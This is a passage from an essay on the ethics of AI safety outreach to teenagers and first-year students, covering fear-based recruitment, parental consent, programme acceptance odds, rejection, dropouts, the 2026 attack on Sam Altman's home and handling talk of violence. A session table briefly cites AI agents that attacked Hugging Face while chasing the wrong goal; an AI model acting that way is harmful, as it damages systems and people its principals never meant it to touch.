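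SPARC, the American programme that the Atlas critic had attended, teaches talented high-school students quantitative and reasoning skills over two weeks. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) records a final "exit grant" of $180,000 in August 2024. Non-Trivial also lost its funding when Good Ventures stopped paying for high-school programmes, and in its review of 2024 it sought about $1 million for 2026. It has evidently kept going, since *Non-trivial Fellowship*, a listing on a scholarship website, gives an application deadline of January 21, 2027. Judging by its public statement, Good Ventures did not leave because of safeguarding problems. It said its withdrawal from several small areas did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

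### The organizers' argument about schools

Organizers tried ordinary schools before they tried talented pupils with scholarships. Bullock and Low's *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* reports that in 2018 Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) gave 106 workshops to 2,580 people, mostly in high schools, then stopped because it couldn't keep students involved. Catherine Low and colleagues' *High school EA outreach* (2019) totals the results of this and similar efforts. More than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change career plans, and another 10 to 20 to eat less meat or raise money for recommended charities.

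Buck argued in an essay the following year that these results had made people too gloomy. He said the projects had been short and had reached pupils more or less at random, and that the same approach would fail with university students too. He wanted longer programmes for carefully chosen teenagers. He reported that about two-thirds of the people at a small workshop he had run had heard of effective altruism before they were 18, and that many of the committed people he knew wished they had heard of it sooner.

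Another advantage he listed was that younger people might be easier to "convert" because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. This would be parents' main objection. Several readers disliked the word "convert," and Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours said he preferred to give people information that helped them make better decisions by their own standards.

Todd's evidence against the workshop's show of hands came from the movement's own survey. Its most engaged members had first heard about the movement at a median age of 22, and engagement peaked among people who got involved at 20. He later corrected part of his analysis in Buck's favour, finding that people who got involved at 15 to 17 were more engaged than those who joined at 40. Neither result shows that early recruitment causes commitment, since the survey excludes teenagers who heard the pitch and never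 came back.

Peter Hurford warned that good students try hard to please adults, so they may enthusiastically endorse ideas they don't hold very strongly. Neel Nanda thought recruiting in schools was more ethically questionable than at universities, although he had gone to ESPR at 17 and thought it had helped him a lot. He also knew people who had had bad experiences there. When someone replied that teenagers would pick up other values anyway, Nanda answered that most never encounter an influence so strong and deliberate.

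Teachers and presenters disagree about how easily pupils are persuaded. Jessica McCurdy, who had taught some of these sessions, thought high-schoolers usually just believe the presenter. But a pupil who presented the material at a selective school met much more scepticism than expected, including from 13- and 14-year-olds who asked whether buying less factory-farmed meat would simply make it cheaper. A presenter will probably have both kinds of pupil in one class but notice only those who speak.

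In a notice for people who run such programmes, the Centre for Effective Altruism set no age limit but asked them to fill in a one-minute form so that its community health team could offer advice (CEA, 2021). It considered the extra risks worth tracking and reducing, but did not think they normally justified significantly changing, delaying or scaling down a project. That seems wrong for minors, because a project should wait until someone has checked its staff.

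Recruiters' own timelines also make schools an odd place to recruit. A pupil who is 15 in late 2026 will turn 18 in 2029. A recruiter who accepts Coxon's one-year deadline could use her only if she left school, and one who expects the danger to take decades can wait until she gets to university. The case is stronger if advanced AI is eight or ten years away, because the pupil's choice of subjects could then matter. But as Todd pointed out, the usual advice to bright 16-year-olds, such as keeping their options open with quantitative subjects, is already good and widely known.

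### What earlier warnings did

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, American prisons invited teenagers who were in trouble, or at risk of it, to see where they could end up. In some versions, called Scared Straight, inmates described prison life in the most brutal terms they could. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine trials that randomly or nearly randomly assigned 946 young people, almost all boys, to a visit or a comparison group. In the seven trials with usable results, the odds of later offending were about 1.7 times as high in the visit group as in the comparison group.

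The review is the best available evidence that well-meaning adults can frighten teenagers and make things worse. It can't show that a lesson about AI would have the same effect, because pupils in such a lesson have committed no crimes, nobody shouts at them, and there is no equivalent of reoffending to measure. But it does show why organizers shouldn't rely on their own impression that a frightening session went well.

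Climate change is closer to AI in that no teenager can fix it alone. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Anxiety in Children and Young People and Their Beliefs About Government Responses to Climate Change*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% thought humanity was doomed. Distress was linked to the belief that governments were failing. A single online survey can't show whether lessons, news, floods or temperament caused the worry, and saying that worry affects daily life is not a diagnosis. Still, the results suggest that some young people in any large audience may already feel that the future is hopeless.

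American schools faced a similar argument about nuclear war in the 1980s. Monitoring the Future, an annual national survey, found that the share of male high school seniors who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. In 1983 the Union of Concerned Scientists and teachers' unions published *Choices*, a course on conflict and nuclear war. Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn attacked such lessons in their 1985 essay *Terrorizing Children*, arguing that activists were using poor research to justify scaring pupils. Some of the research was weak, such as a study in which the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack questioned more than a thousand pupils about nuclear weapons but did not choose them at random. The national survey was much sounder. *Choices* can't have caused the rise it found, because the course was published afterward. The survey doesn't show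 whether the lessons then calmed pupils or frightened them further.

Young people fear AI for different reasons, and surveys rarely isolate the fear of extinction. In 2025 Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found that 41% of Americans aged 13 to 28 felt anxious about AI and 36% felt excited. In their 2026 survey, excitement had fallen sharply and anger had risen, while anxiety had hardly changed. The Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025 found that 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. A speaker should find out what an anxious 16-year-old is worried about before telling her about human extinction.

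### Standards for minors

Nobody should recruit minors to AI safety as a cause, though anyone competent may teach them about it. In practice, teaching becomes recruiting when the speaker goes beyond helping pupils understand the argument and follows up with those who agreed. A 16-year-old who finds the argument convincing may want to do something about it, and adults routinely let teenagers campaign about the climate. She should be free to ask how, and the speaker can answer her or suggest a book, but he shouldn't take her email address or report her as a success to a funder.

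Parents should know beforehand what the session covers, who runs it and who pays. A letter is enough for an ordinary school lesson, but a residential course, a payment or private mentoring needs written consent. Some parents will object because the subject sounds mad, and their children may lose a good opportunity. A few teenagers can't safely discuss anything personal with their parents, so a safeguarding lead must be able to make exceptions. These cases don't justify a general policy of secrecy. Telling parents can even help with funding. Leaf raised £5,600 from participants' parents in early 2024.

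Material for minors should give good reasons for both worry and doubt, because experts on AI are divided. A speaker who thinks extinction is likely may see this as false balance, but it differs from giving equal time to people who deny that smoking causes cancer, since experts agree that it does. If the evidence on AI became much clearer, the lesson should change.

No payment should depend on what a pupil believes. A programme can pay fares, replace lost wages from a summer job and give scholarships so that poor pupils can attend, and it should promise this money before the course begins. Prizes are harder to keep neutral. None of the programmes above is known to have required pupils to agree about AI, but a prize for the project with the most "impact" favours projects that fit the sponsor's view of what matters. Including someone from outside the movement on the judging panel would help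 offset this, as would a prize for the best argument against the sponsor.

An adult who knows how to respond to distress should be in the room, or on the call if the session is online. Most pupils may be fine without one. Low and colleagues found that many pupils thought human extinction much more likely than the experts did, and suspected that discussing it reassured more pupils than it disturbed. Small programmes may object to the cost of an extra adult, but in a school the usual teacher can fill the role. A club that can't find such an adult should leave minors to someone who can.

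The best argument against this caution is that teenagers already meet these claims online, in unbalanced form and without a parent or teacher present. A pupil who has watched a video about AI murdering an engineer deserves a serious account from somebody who will answer her questions. Organizers had less reason to make this argument before 2026. In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, Harris (2023) asked 63 British teenagers on Leaf's programmes where they had first or mainly heard of effective altruism, and the most common answers included Leaf itself, Non-Trivial and school. But effective altruism never had an audience like the one for Coxon's post. The argument gives schools a strong reason to teach the subject, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to recruit the pupils afterwards.

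### What remains in the first year of university

Most first-year students are adults, so most of the rules above no longer apply to them. Many students in Scotland and a few elsewhere in Britain start university at 17, so a club should check students' ages before taking them on overnight trips. For the adults, the case for special care rests on their circumstances rather than their age, although Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that age still matters a little.

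A student in her first month has few friends who can tell her that an idea sounds wrong. If the first people to invite her to dinner run an AI safety club, she may lose most of her social life by disagreeing with them. She is also likely to defer to older students, because their knowledge of the university makes them seem knowledgeable about other subjects too. An organizer who took the introductory course only last year can correct this impression by saying so when he introduces himself.

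A first-year student's choice of subject may also still be open, especially in the United States, where students often choose a major in their second year. This makes her valuable to recruiters, but it also means a mistake could set her back. Harris found that Leaf's online courses about choosing a degree changed which degrees some teenagers chose. A club should assume that it can have the same effect on a new student.

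Clubs should therefore not ask first-year students for a career commitment in their first term. They can invite these students to talks, teach them, provide food and answer questions about jobs, but shouldn't ask them to change their subject, pledge to work on AI safety, apply for a career programme or take over the club. An introductory course is compatible with this because it takes only a few hours a week, but a deadline as early as the Virginia club's leaves newcomers little time to see what else the university offers. A second intake in January would solve this problem.

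Organizers have some good objections to making first-year students wait until Christmas. British banks invite first-year students to apply for short placements in their first term, and few people think the students are too vulnerable for this. The comparison is partly fair, but banks don't tell students that everyone may die if they choose another career. A student who came to university because of AI risk may find the wait patronizing, but the rule only limits what the club asks of her, so she can still apply for anything she likes. Losing a term also matters a lot by Coxon's deadline, but hardly any first-year student could do useful technical research within a year, so the club loses little by waiting.

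The rule would be easy to get round. An organizer could encourage first-years to switch to computer science without asking them to, by mentioning at dinner every week that his friends have all done so. A university officer could check for this by asking some first-years, after Christmas, whether anyone in the club had encouraged them to change their plans.

### One session for two audiences

Suppose a student from the university club agrees to give the same 45-minute session twice, once to a class of 15-year-olds and once to first-year students in the fifth week of term. The school sends parents this note a week ahead:

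> On Tuesday a student from the university's AI safety club will help teach your child's computing lesson. The class will discuss how AI systems can go wrong and why researchers disagree about whether very advanced AI could threaten human survival. The club is not paying the school and will not collect pupils' details. Ms Patel will be there throughout. If you have concerns, or your child tends to worry about this sort of thing, please let her know. The material is on the school website.

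The two sessions cover the same ideas in the same order.

| Minutes | 15-year-olds, in class | First-year students, at the club |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The speaker says who he is, who funds the club, and that experts disagree. | He says the same, and adds that the club hopes some of them will join. |
| 5–15 | Pupils write instructions for a robot that tidies bedrooms. Others look for ways to obey them and still ruin the room. | He explains the argument for catastrophe, using the agents that attacked Hugging Face as an example of a system chasing the wrong goal. |
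| 15–22 | He explains why some researchers fear that a much more capable system could kill people, even everyone, and why others think that very unlikely. | He gives the figures from both expert surveys, with the low response rate, and the strongest objection he knows. |
| 22–33 | In pairs, pupils sort eight short arguments into good and bad ones, whichever side they support. | Small groups try to answer the objection, then try to answer their own answer. |
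| 33–42 | Pupils write questions on slips without names. Ms Patel picks them out and reads them. | Students ask questions aloud or stay quiet. |
| 42–45 | He describes some of the people working on the problem. Ms Patel says when she is free to talk. | He gives the dates of the next talk and of both course intakes. |

The robot exercise lets pupils discover for themselves how an instruction can go wrong, and its humor helps. The speaker mentions extinction halfway through, in one calm explanation that includes the objections, and leaves time to discuss it afterwards. He doesn't give the pupils survey percentages unless someone asks, because a class may remember "10%" and forget the qualifications. The first-year students get the numbers because they may soon use them to decide how to spend their time.

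One of the slips in the school session will probably ask whether everyone is going to die. The speaker could answer:

> Some people who study AI are afraid of that, and others think it's very unlikely. I can't tell you for certain who's right. I'm more worried than most people, which is why I joined the club. But it isn't your job to fix this, and you don't have to decide today what you think.

If the pupils want to know the speaker's own view, he should give it briefly and honestly. He shouldn't tell them that everything will be fine, since he doesn't believe it and some of them would notice. If a first-year student asked the same question, he could give his own estimate and explain how he reached it, and she could then argue against it.

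The speaker does not take a list of pupils' names when he leaves the school. A week later, Ms Patel asks the class what they remember and whether anything has been bothering them. If several pupils remember only that the speaker thinks they will die, she should change the session or not run it again.

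## What recruiters owe students after the pitch

A schoolteacher sees her class again a week after a talk on AI. After a similar talk at a university, a student may spend the next year applying to research programmes and be turned down by all of them. By then, the organizer who told her that the field needed her may have graduated.

Recruiters describe the need for more people in strong terms. BlueDot says in *Work with us* that "AI safety needs thousands more people," and in *Startup studio* that about 2,000 people work on it full-time and 100,000 will be needed by 2030. MATS calls reducing the risks from powerful AI one of the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained challenges". A student who believes this will reasonably expect somebody to want her help.

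An organizer doesn't owe a student a place at MATS. He could point out that he doesn't control whom it accepts, and that history departments don't owe their graduates jobs in history. But she is applying partly because of what he told her, so he owes her the odds beforehand and some attention afterwards. How much depends on what he asked her to give up. A student who came to one talk needs very little, but one whom he encouraged to turn down a summer job may need a good deal.

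### Applicants and places

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. The four previous rounds drew between 878 and 1,454 applications. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports these figures. It was posted outside the programme's main website, though MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the same number of places. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest, and about 600 reached mentor review. Most rejected applicants therefore seem to have been turned down before any mentor considered them.

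Demand has grown even faster at SPAR, a part-time programme in which newcomers do a research project with a mentor. Kairos, which runs it, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expects to accept well over 500 people, or perhaps one applicant in 11. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weak, so a well-prepared student has a better chance than that. SPAR has urged people to "apply anyway" if they don't meet all of a project's criteria. This is sound advice, because many past participants didn't, but students also need to know how many places there are. Those who get in are offered a three-month project, not a job. Other programmes are much smaller. Pivotal's nine-week fellowship in London takes about 25 people at a time.

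The available figures for BlueDot Impact cover graduates' outcomes rather than admissions. BlueDot claims more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. If that rate held for all alumni, about 2,500 would have found such roles. But BlueDot's head, Dewi Erwan, estimated in an October 2026 interview on the BlueDot blog that only two to three thousand people in the world work full-time on making AI go well, and presumably many of them never took a BlueDot course. Either the 25% applies to only some graduates, or "impactful roles" include much more than AI safety jobs. A student should ask BlueDot which is true before she treats 25% as her chance of a career in AI safety.

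MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. That is a good record, but it covers only people who were admitted, so an organizer who quotes it should also quote the acceptance rate of one in 18. Applying to five programmes improves a student's odds of getting into at least one, but not fivefold, because the programmes look for similar qualities and the strongest applicants get several offers.

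The field may need people as urgently as recruiters claim, even though SPAR alone received at least twice as many applications in one round as there are full-time workers in the whole field, by Erwan's estimate. Newcomers need experienced people to supervise them and money to live on, and Kairos thinks the worst shortage is of generalists who can start and run projects. When recruiters say "we need you", they usually mean that the field needs somebody, and a field that badly needs generalists can still have nothing to offer a second-year student who has just finished an introductory course.

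### What a rejection means

Unlike a student rejected by a consulting firm, who has lost a job she wanted, a student rejected by MATS may feel that she has lost her chance to help prevent everyone's death, including her own. In the fear-appeal model, the rejection lowers her self-efficacy without reducing the threat. That should push her towards fear control, though nobody seems to have tested this on rejected applicants.

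In *On failing to get EA jobs*, an anonymous applicant lists rejections from a series of AI safety opportunities, mostly in the first round. One organization never replied, and another filled the job before the interview. The applicant says it is common to hear of 600 people applying for 20 places, and that a representative of one institute called its programme so competitive that it was "probably not even worth applying".

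*Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* helps to explain why rejection hurts. It describes people who wanted to improve the world, read everything, completed fellowships and turned down other options. *The Cost of Rejection* points out that people find it easier to shrug off a rejection from one of a hundred places they would like to work than from one of a handful. A recruiter who persuades a student that only AI safety matters leaves her with fewer places she would like to work.

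People who write about being rejected are probably more upset than those who don't, so these accounts can't show how common such distress is. We found no survey of rejected applicants. The accounts also cover jobs across effective altruism, not only in AI safety.

An organizer may help a rejected student by explaining, truthfully, that somebody else took the place, so the work will still get done, and that selectors are often unsure of their decisions. A contributor to *Rejection thread* who had selected applicants recalls not knowing whom to pass and wanting to work with some of the people who were rejected.

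### Students who have changed their plans

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AI might kill her before she could graduate. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which relays what she told Forbes, reports that she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to go back. Nikola Jurković, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety club, argued for leaving on different grounds, saying that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college shortens that career by a year. The AI researcher Gary Marcus disagreed, saying AI was extremely unlikely to match human intelligence within five years. Blair found a job in the field, but a student who dropped out and didn't find one would be less likely to appear in Forbes.

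In October 2026, Marketplace interviewed people at a picnic in San Francisco held to discuss slowing AI down. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a Pivotal fellowship that paid a third as much. Skye Gunasekaran was questioning her plans for a doctorate. Elliot Callender, who had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month, said he now uses crosswalks while cars are still coming, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit if he doesn't have long to live. His arithmetic holds for someone who expects to live only a few more years, but the chance of being hit when stepping in front of moving cars is surely higher than one in 100 million.

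These are individual cases, and none shows that a club persuaded anyone to leave university. No count of such departures was found. Kairos says many more people are making "highly risky lateral moves", including dropping out, but gives no number.

An organizer who hears that a student is thinking of leaving university should ask whether she has a written job offer, how long her money would last, whether the university would let her return, and, if she is studying abroad, what would happen to her visa. A leave of absence gives her as much time to work on AI as withdrawing does, and it leaves her much better off if no catastrophe has happened in three years.

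### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. He had warned of "impending extinction" in his writings, according to court filings cited in *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax. PauseAI said he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier, had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment in a statement quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

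The accused man pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Those charges carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he was receiving treatment by July 8, and that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but his lawyers were not seeking it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. Its outcome is unconfirmed.

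Transformer suggests that the attack "may have been a foreseeable consequence" of a technical community raising the alarm before it had built a broad movement to turn people's fear and anger into political action. One case can't establish this, nor can it show that the warnings played no part. Nobody knows what the man would have done if he had never heard that AI might cause extinction, and very many people have heard it without attacking anyone. He may have joined the forum because he was already frightened. Someone with psychosis may build delusions around whatever is in the news. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* noted soon after the arrest that it was unclear what had moved him from online discussion to violence.

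Organizers have duties to students whichever explanation is right, because anyone who tells thousands of people that the world may end will reach some who are already ill or desperate.

### Before and after an application

A club can give students honest odds in an email when applications open:

> Applications for MATS and SPAR open this month, and we're happy to read drafts. MATS had 2,210 applications for about 120 places in summer 2026. SPAR had 6,000 for its latest round and expected to take well over 500 people. Both programmes turn down most applicants, including some who would have done well, and you may never find out why. We'd advise against turning down another job or leaving your course because you've applied. If you want to talk about the result, good or bad, Priya, who has no part in any selection, will be in the café on the last Thursday of every month.

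The club should also tell students how long the search may take. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that there is no clear path to a job, tells readers to expect about a year of training and job hunting, and advises them to make sure they can afford it. Clubs can't publish honest odds unless programmes release the figures, so funders could require each programme to report applications and offers after every round.

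Giving rejected applicants feedback is mainly the programmes' job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, collects rejection letters from more than 20 programmes. Almost every programme told people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken all its courses. A few sent only generic sentences, but others did much better. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, explained what had made past applicants stand out. MATS gave one person who had reached the third round long comments on a work test, many of them generated by a language model. The training programme ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, including ones for people who are too young, overqualified or nearly good enough.

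One reader of the essay pointed out that individual feedback takes time and can create legal risk, and suggested giving more of it to applicants who get further. The reader also suggested describing what strong and weak answers to a task looked like, which programmes with thousands of applicants could do. Applicants can then compare their own answers with those descriptions.

The essay mainly aims to keep people from dropping out of the field. It sorts rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied for the wrong kind of work, and "long-shots", whom it describes as probably unskilled or not very intelligent. One application can't show that much about a person. The essay tends to treat leaving AI safety as a loss, although for some students it will be a good decision. "Reapply next time" is poor comfort to a student who believes Jacob Coxon's one-year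 deadline. A rejection letter could add that she doesn't have to try again, and that plenty of sensible people who worry about AI do other work.

Clubs can explain what rejected students might do instead. A commenter on *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for?* guessed that more than 95% of high-impact jobs lie outside organizations that identify with effective altruism. Another thought people should aim to become very good at useful skills, not to get a job in a particular field. The blog Cold Takes advises people to build skills outside AI rather than rush into an AI job that fits them poorly, and warns against a "time to be a hero" attitude. A student who joins a hospital's cybersecurity team or becomes a civil servant will learn something valuable whether or not she returns to AI safety. She can also write to her representative about AI, give money, or leave the issue alone and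 study something unrelated, such as marine biology. An organizer should be slow to suggest that a newly rejected student start recruiting others, because that would bring more applicants to the programmes that have just turned her down.

Much of the help programmes advertise goes to the people most likely to succeed. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* describes scouting for "high-potential" participants, introducing people to hiring managers and giving small grants to those ready to build something. It also describes an online community where members share job leads. Horizon, which prepares people for policy work, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. This makes sense for organizations trying to fill jobs, but a struggling student probably won't be chosen, so her own club and university have to look out for her.

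### When a student is struggling

A student organizer can't diagnose anyone, but he can notice when a member of an AI safety club has stopped sleeping properly, misses classes she used to attend, no longer sees friends outside the club, or is spending her savings because she doesn't expect to need them. People in the club can mistake any of these for commitment. He should therefore pay more attention to how she is living than to how likely she thinks extinction is. A student who hasn't eaten properly for a week is not fine even if she puts the risk at 5%, and one who puts it at 60% may be fine if she still plays football every Saturday.

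He should talk to her in private, ask how she is and listen. Then he can offer to sit with her while she contacts the university's counselling service, or walk there with her. If she talks about wanting to die, he should ask directly whether she is thinking of suicide. Mental health guidance generally advises that asking does not put the idea into someone's head. If she may be in immediate danger, he should stay with her and call emergency services. Anyone in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour, and people in Britain can call Samaritans on 116 123.

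The organizer shouldn't try to counsel a frightened student himself, because he may have caused her fear and may share it. Telling her to put her fear into research makes feeling better depend on getting research done. If she worries that a counsellor will think she is mad, he can point out that the counsellor doesn't need an opinion on AI to help her sleep. He can also tell her that she is allowed to ignore AI for a month, and make sure the club sends her no recruitment emails during that time.

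A university officer can make this easier by giving the club the name of a contact in the counselling service at the start of the year. Kairos could ask each club for that name before releasing any money. An organizer could also ask the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team about a difficult case, but an outside team can't check on a student in person.

People who see someone regularly have the best chance of noticing that something is wrong. The parents of the man accused of attacking Altman's home said that he had recently begun to have mental health problems and that they had been trying to get him treatment, according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). A forum moderator who sees 34 messages from someone in two years has much less to go on.

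### Talk of violence

A club should say in its first meeting, and on any forum it runs, that it opposes violence and threats against anyone, including people who build AI. It should also decide beforehand who will handle worrying remarks, so that a young student moderator doesn't have to work out what to do alone. These steps are a starting point, and the university may have its own procedure.

| What the organizer hears | What he should do |
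|---|---|
| A general question about whether violence could ever be justified | Answer that the club rejects it, and explain why. If the student keeps returning to the subject, talk to him alone. |
| A joke or an admiring remark about an attack | Object at once, in front of whoever heard it, and speak to the person afterwards. |
| An ambiguous remark about a real person, such as "somebody should stop him" | Ask what the student meant that same day. Keep a copy of any message, and tell the university's student welfare or security office unless the explanation is clearly innocent. |
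| A target together with a plan, a weapon or a journey | Call the emergency services immediately, then campus security. Don't promise secrecy or wait for the committee to agree. |

A moderator who deletes an ambiguous message and moves on protects the forum's reputation, but nobody finds out what the writer meant. Banning the writer may also cut him off from the only people who would notice if he got worse.

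Organizers can also overreact. Most students who say something dark about a chief executive will never hurt anyone, and a police report could do lasting harm to a student who is ill or in the country on a visa. These are good reasons to ask what an ambiguous remark meant before calling the police, but they don't justify waiting when a student has named a target and bought a ticket.

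## Do people recruited by fear make good safety researchers?

Organizers who lead with extinction usually hope that some of the students they alarm will go on to do useful research. Fear may attract different people than an interesting technical problem would, sharpen or spoil their thinking once they are working, and change how long they stay. People tend to argue about these effects together, but some could easily be good and others bad. For example, fear might recruit talented people who do excellent work for two years and then burn out.

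No well-known study compares AI safety researchers by what first drew them in, so the evidence is all indirect. Some comes from essays by people in the field about themselves and their friends, and the rest from psychological studies of students and employees doing other kinds of work.

### Whom fear attracts

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers of LessWrong that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, the problem of making powerful AI do what its makers intend. One reader replied that the post would make them neither happier nor more productive. Another said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they now saw that nobody knew what to do and that they couldn't leave it to the experts. Nobody knows whether the reader it recruited would have been a better researcher than the one it put off.

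Recruiting by fear may select the wrong people. A frightening message loses people the field needs if Theo Hawking is right that zeal drives away careful sceptics and Andrew Ng is right that talk of extinction puts pupils off AI. It may also attract people who were already anxious. A LessWrong commenter knew two people who were in despair about the environment and thought both had an anxiety disorder that worrying about the environment helped them not to notice. If such recruits later struggle, the message may not have caused the trouble, but it did bring them to a job where they would think about catastrophe all day.

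The best argument for recruiting through fear is that it gives researchers a reason to turn down jobs at companies that are making AI more powerful. A student who joins because neural networks are fascinating can find equally fascinating problems at such a company, probably for more money. But fear isn't always a strong enough reason to refuse, as Jacob Coxon's career showed.

People can be convinced that AI is dangerous without being frightened. Several people on LessWrong say they think AI will probably wipe out humanity but don't feel the dread that others describe. One would much rather build new things than prevent disasters, and is disappointed that prevention is needed. A recruiter would be wrong to count such people as evidence that fear works, since a calm explanation might have persuaded them just as well.

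### The case for working under fear

Ajeya Cotra defends guilt as a motive in *The missing mood about EA guilt*. She works well over forty hours a week out of a sense of moral obligation, and feels guilty when she falls short. Without that obligation, she says, she would not attempt ambitious and frightening things and would have a much more relaxed job, such as "pilates mom". Guilt is different from fear, but the writers she is answering tend to treat guilt as a fear of being a bad person, so her reply is relevant to both.

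Cotra's main argument is that people who tell effective altruists to drop their guilt wouldn't say the same to someone who cheats on a spouse or steals from customers. They must think that choosing a useful career isn't that kind of moral duty, and she wants them to say so openly. She compares them to an atheist whose friend, a Catholic priest, resents his vow of celibacy and feels guilty about lusting after a stranger. The atheist tells the priest not to judge himself, since the priest doesn't judge other people for having sex. Cotra thinks the priest needs to hear either support for his vow or an argument that Catholicism is false. She also doubts that Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, would have done more if he had felt less burdened.

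This is a good reply to anyone who says guilt never helps, but it is weaker as advice to recruiters. Cotra is describing a conscience she already had, and a student who has one doesn't need an organizer to frighten her. Cotra also concedes that some people hold themselves back by dwelling on their faults, and that too much guilt can interfere with creativity and courage, which often achieve more than self-sacrifice. One reader answered that extreme guilt had never made them a better person. Another thought the disagreement was mostly a matter of temperament. That seems likely, and it would mean that no single message suits every recruit.

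Fear may also keep a researcher's attention on the danger. Over several years, she can easily drift from the problem that matters to the one that is easiest to publish, and excitement does little to prevent this. A reader of Richard Ngo's essay on the subject blamed excitement without caution for the AI race itself. Someone else replied that Google had sounded afraid when it dropped its earlier caution to keep up with OpenAI and Microsoft, so fear can evidently mislead people too. Even a researcher who isn't frightened could guard against drift by asking herself every few months whether her project would still matter if it worked.

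### What the field's own writers say against it

Nate Soares, who wants people to speak up about AI danger, has also written one of the field's best-known criticisms of guilt. In *Replacing guilt* (2015), the first post of a long series, he calls guilt unhealthy and inefficient and says it is especially common among effective altruists. He describes some people who regularly work to exhaustion because they feel guilty if they stop sooner.

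Later in the series, Soares compares guilt to a threat. A villager who threatens to break the legs of anyone who steals his food hopes never to have to do it. If he is breaking legs every week, the threat has failed. Guilt works when it stops a person from ever punching a stranger, but it has failed if they feel it every Sunday night about the work they didn't do. Feeling bad then makes it harder to work, which gives them more to feel bad about. He thinks they should treat each lapse as a result in an experiment, ask what set it off, and try something else.

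He does not think a person's mood should track the state of the world. People have perhaps a dozen degrees of grimness, and if their mood followed the world's troubles, they would stay at the grimmest until they died. He would have them save grimness for when the task in front of them is hard. That is why he can urge people to sound the alarm and also tell them to go on picnics.

Soares reports that three people told him he had broken their motivation. One cared less about the work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and a third could no longer use guilt as motivation. He considered this partly a success, because he meant to replace guilt with something better. But an organizer who uses fear to recruit students and then tells them to stop being afraid may find that some of them had no other reason to be in the field.

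Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work on OpenAI's governance team, makes a similar case against fear in *From fear to excitement* (2023), which opens his series "Replacing Fear". First, fear makes it hard to start, as when a student puts off an assignment because she can't bear to think of doing it badly. Second, it is a poor guide to decisions. Knowing what you want to avoid is enough to choose between two options, but it hardly narrows down the many options that most decisions offer. Ngo's examples are people who spend years on a degree or a career they don't want because they are too afraid to consider alternatives. Finally, fear sets people against themselves, and someone driven by it now will probably still be driven by it when she is twice as successful.

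The point about steering applies especially well to research, because a doctoral student can't work out which experiment to run next just from the goal of preventing extinction. She may take the first project anyone offers because doing something feels safer than doing nothing.

Ngo thinks fear is often useful for getting started, for example when someone has to work through dull prerequisites before reaching the part they enjoy, as long as they rely on it less over time. On that view, a frightening first message might do no harm if the club then helped students find work they liked. Repeating the alarm at every meeting would make it harder for students to stop relying on fear.

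A commenter who agreed with Ngo made the argument most relevant to research. A frightened person who meets an unexpected difficulty knows she may despair if the problem turns out to be harder, so she has a motive to explain the difficulty away and may solve an easier, imaginary version of the problem. Other readers objected that fear of losing a job gets people out of bed and makes them polite to their colleagues. One reply described a woman whose fear of dismissal also stopped her from looking honestly at how badly things were going, so she didn't change and lost the job.

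None of these writers offers data, and Ngo says he is drawing on his own experience. In the comments on another copy of the essay, a reader connected his argument to psychologists' distinction between approach and avoidance motivation, and cited a 2014 paper on the harm that too much avoidance does. The reader later withdrew that reference and recommended a 2019 overview, which also discusses when avoidance is useful or even better than approach.

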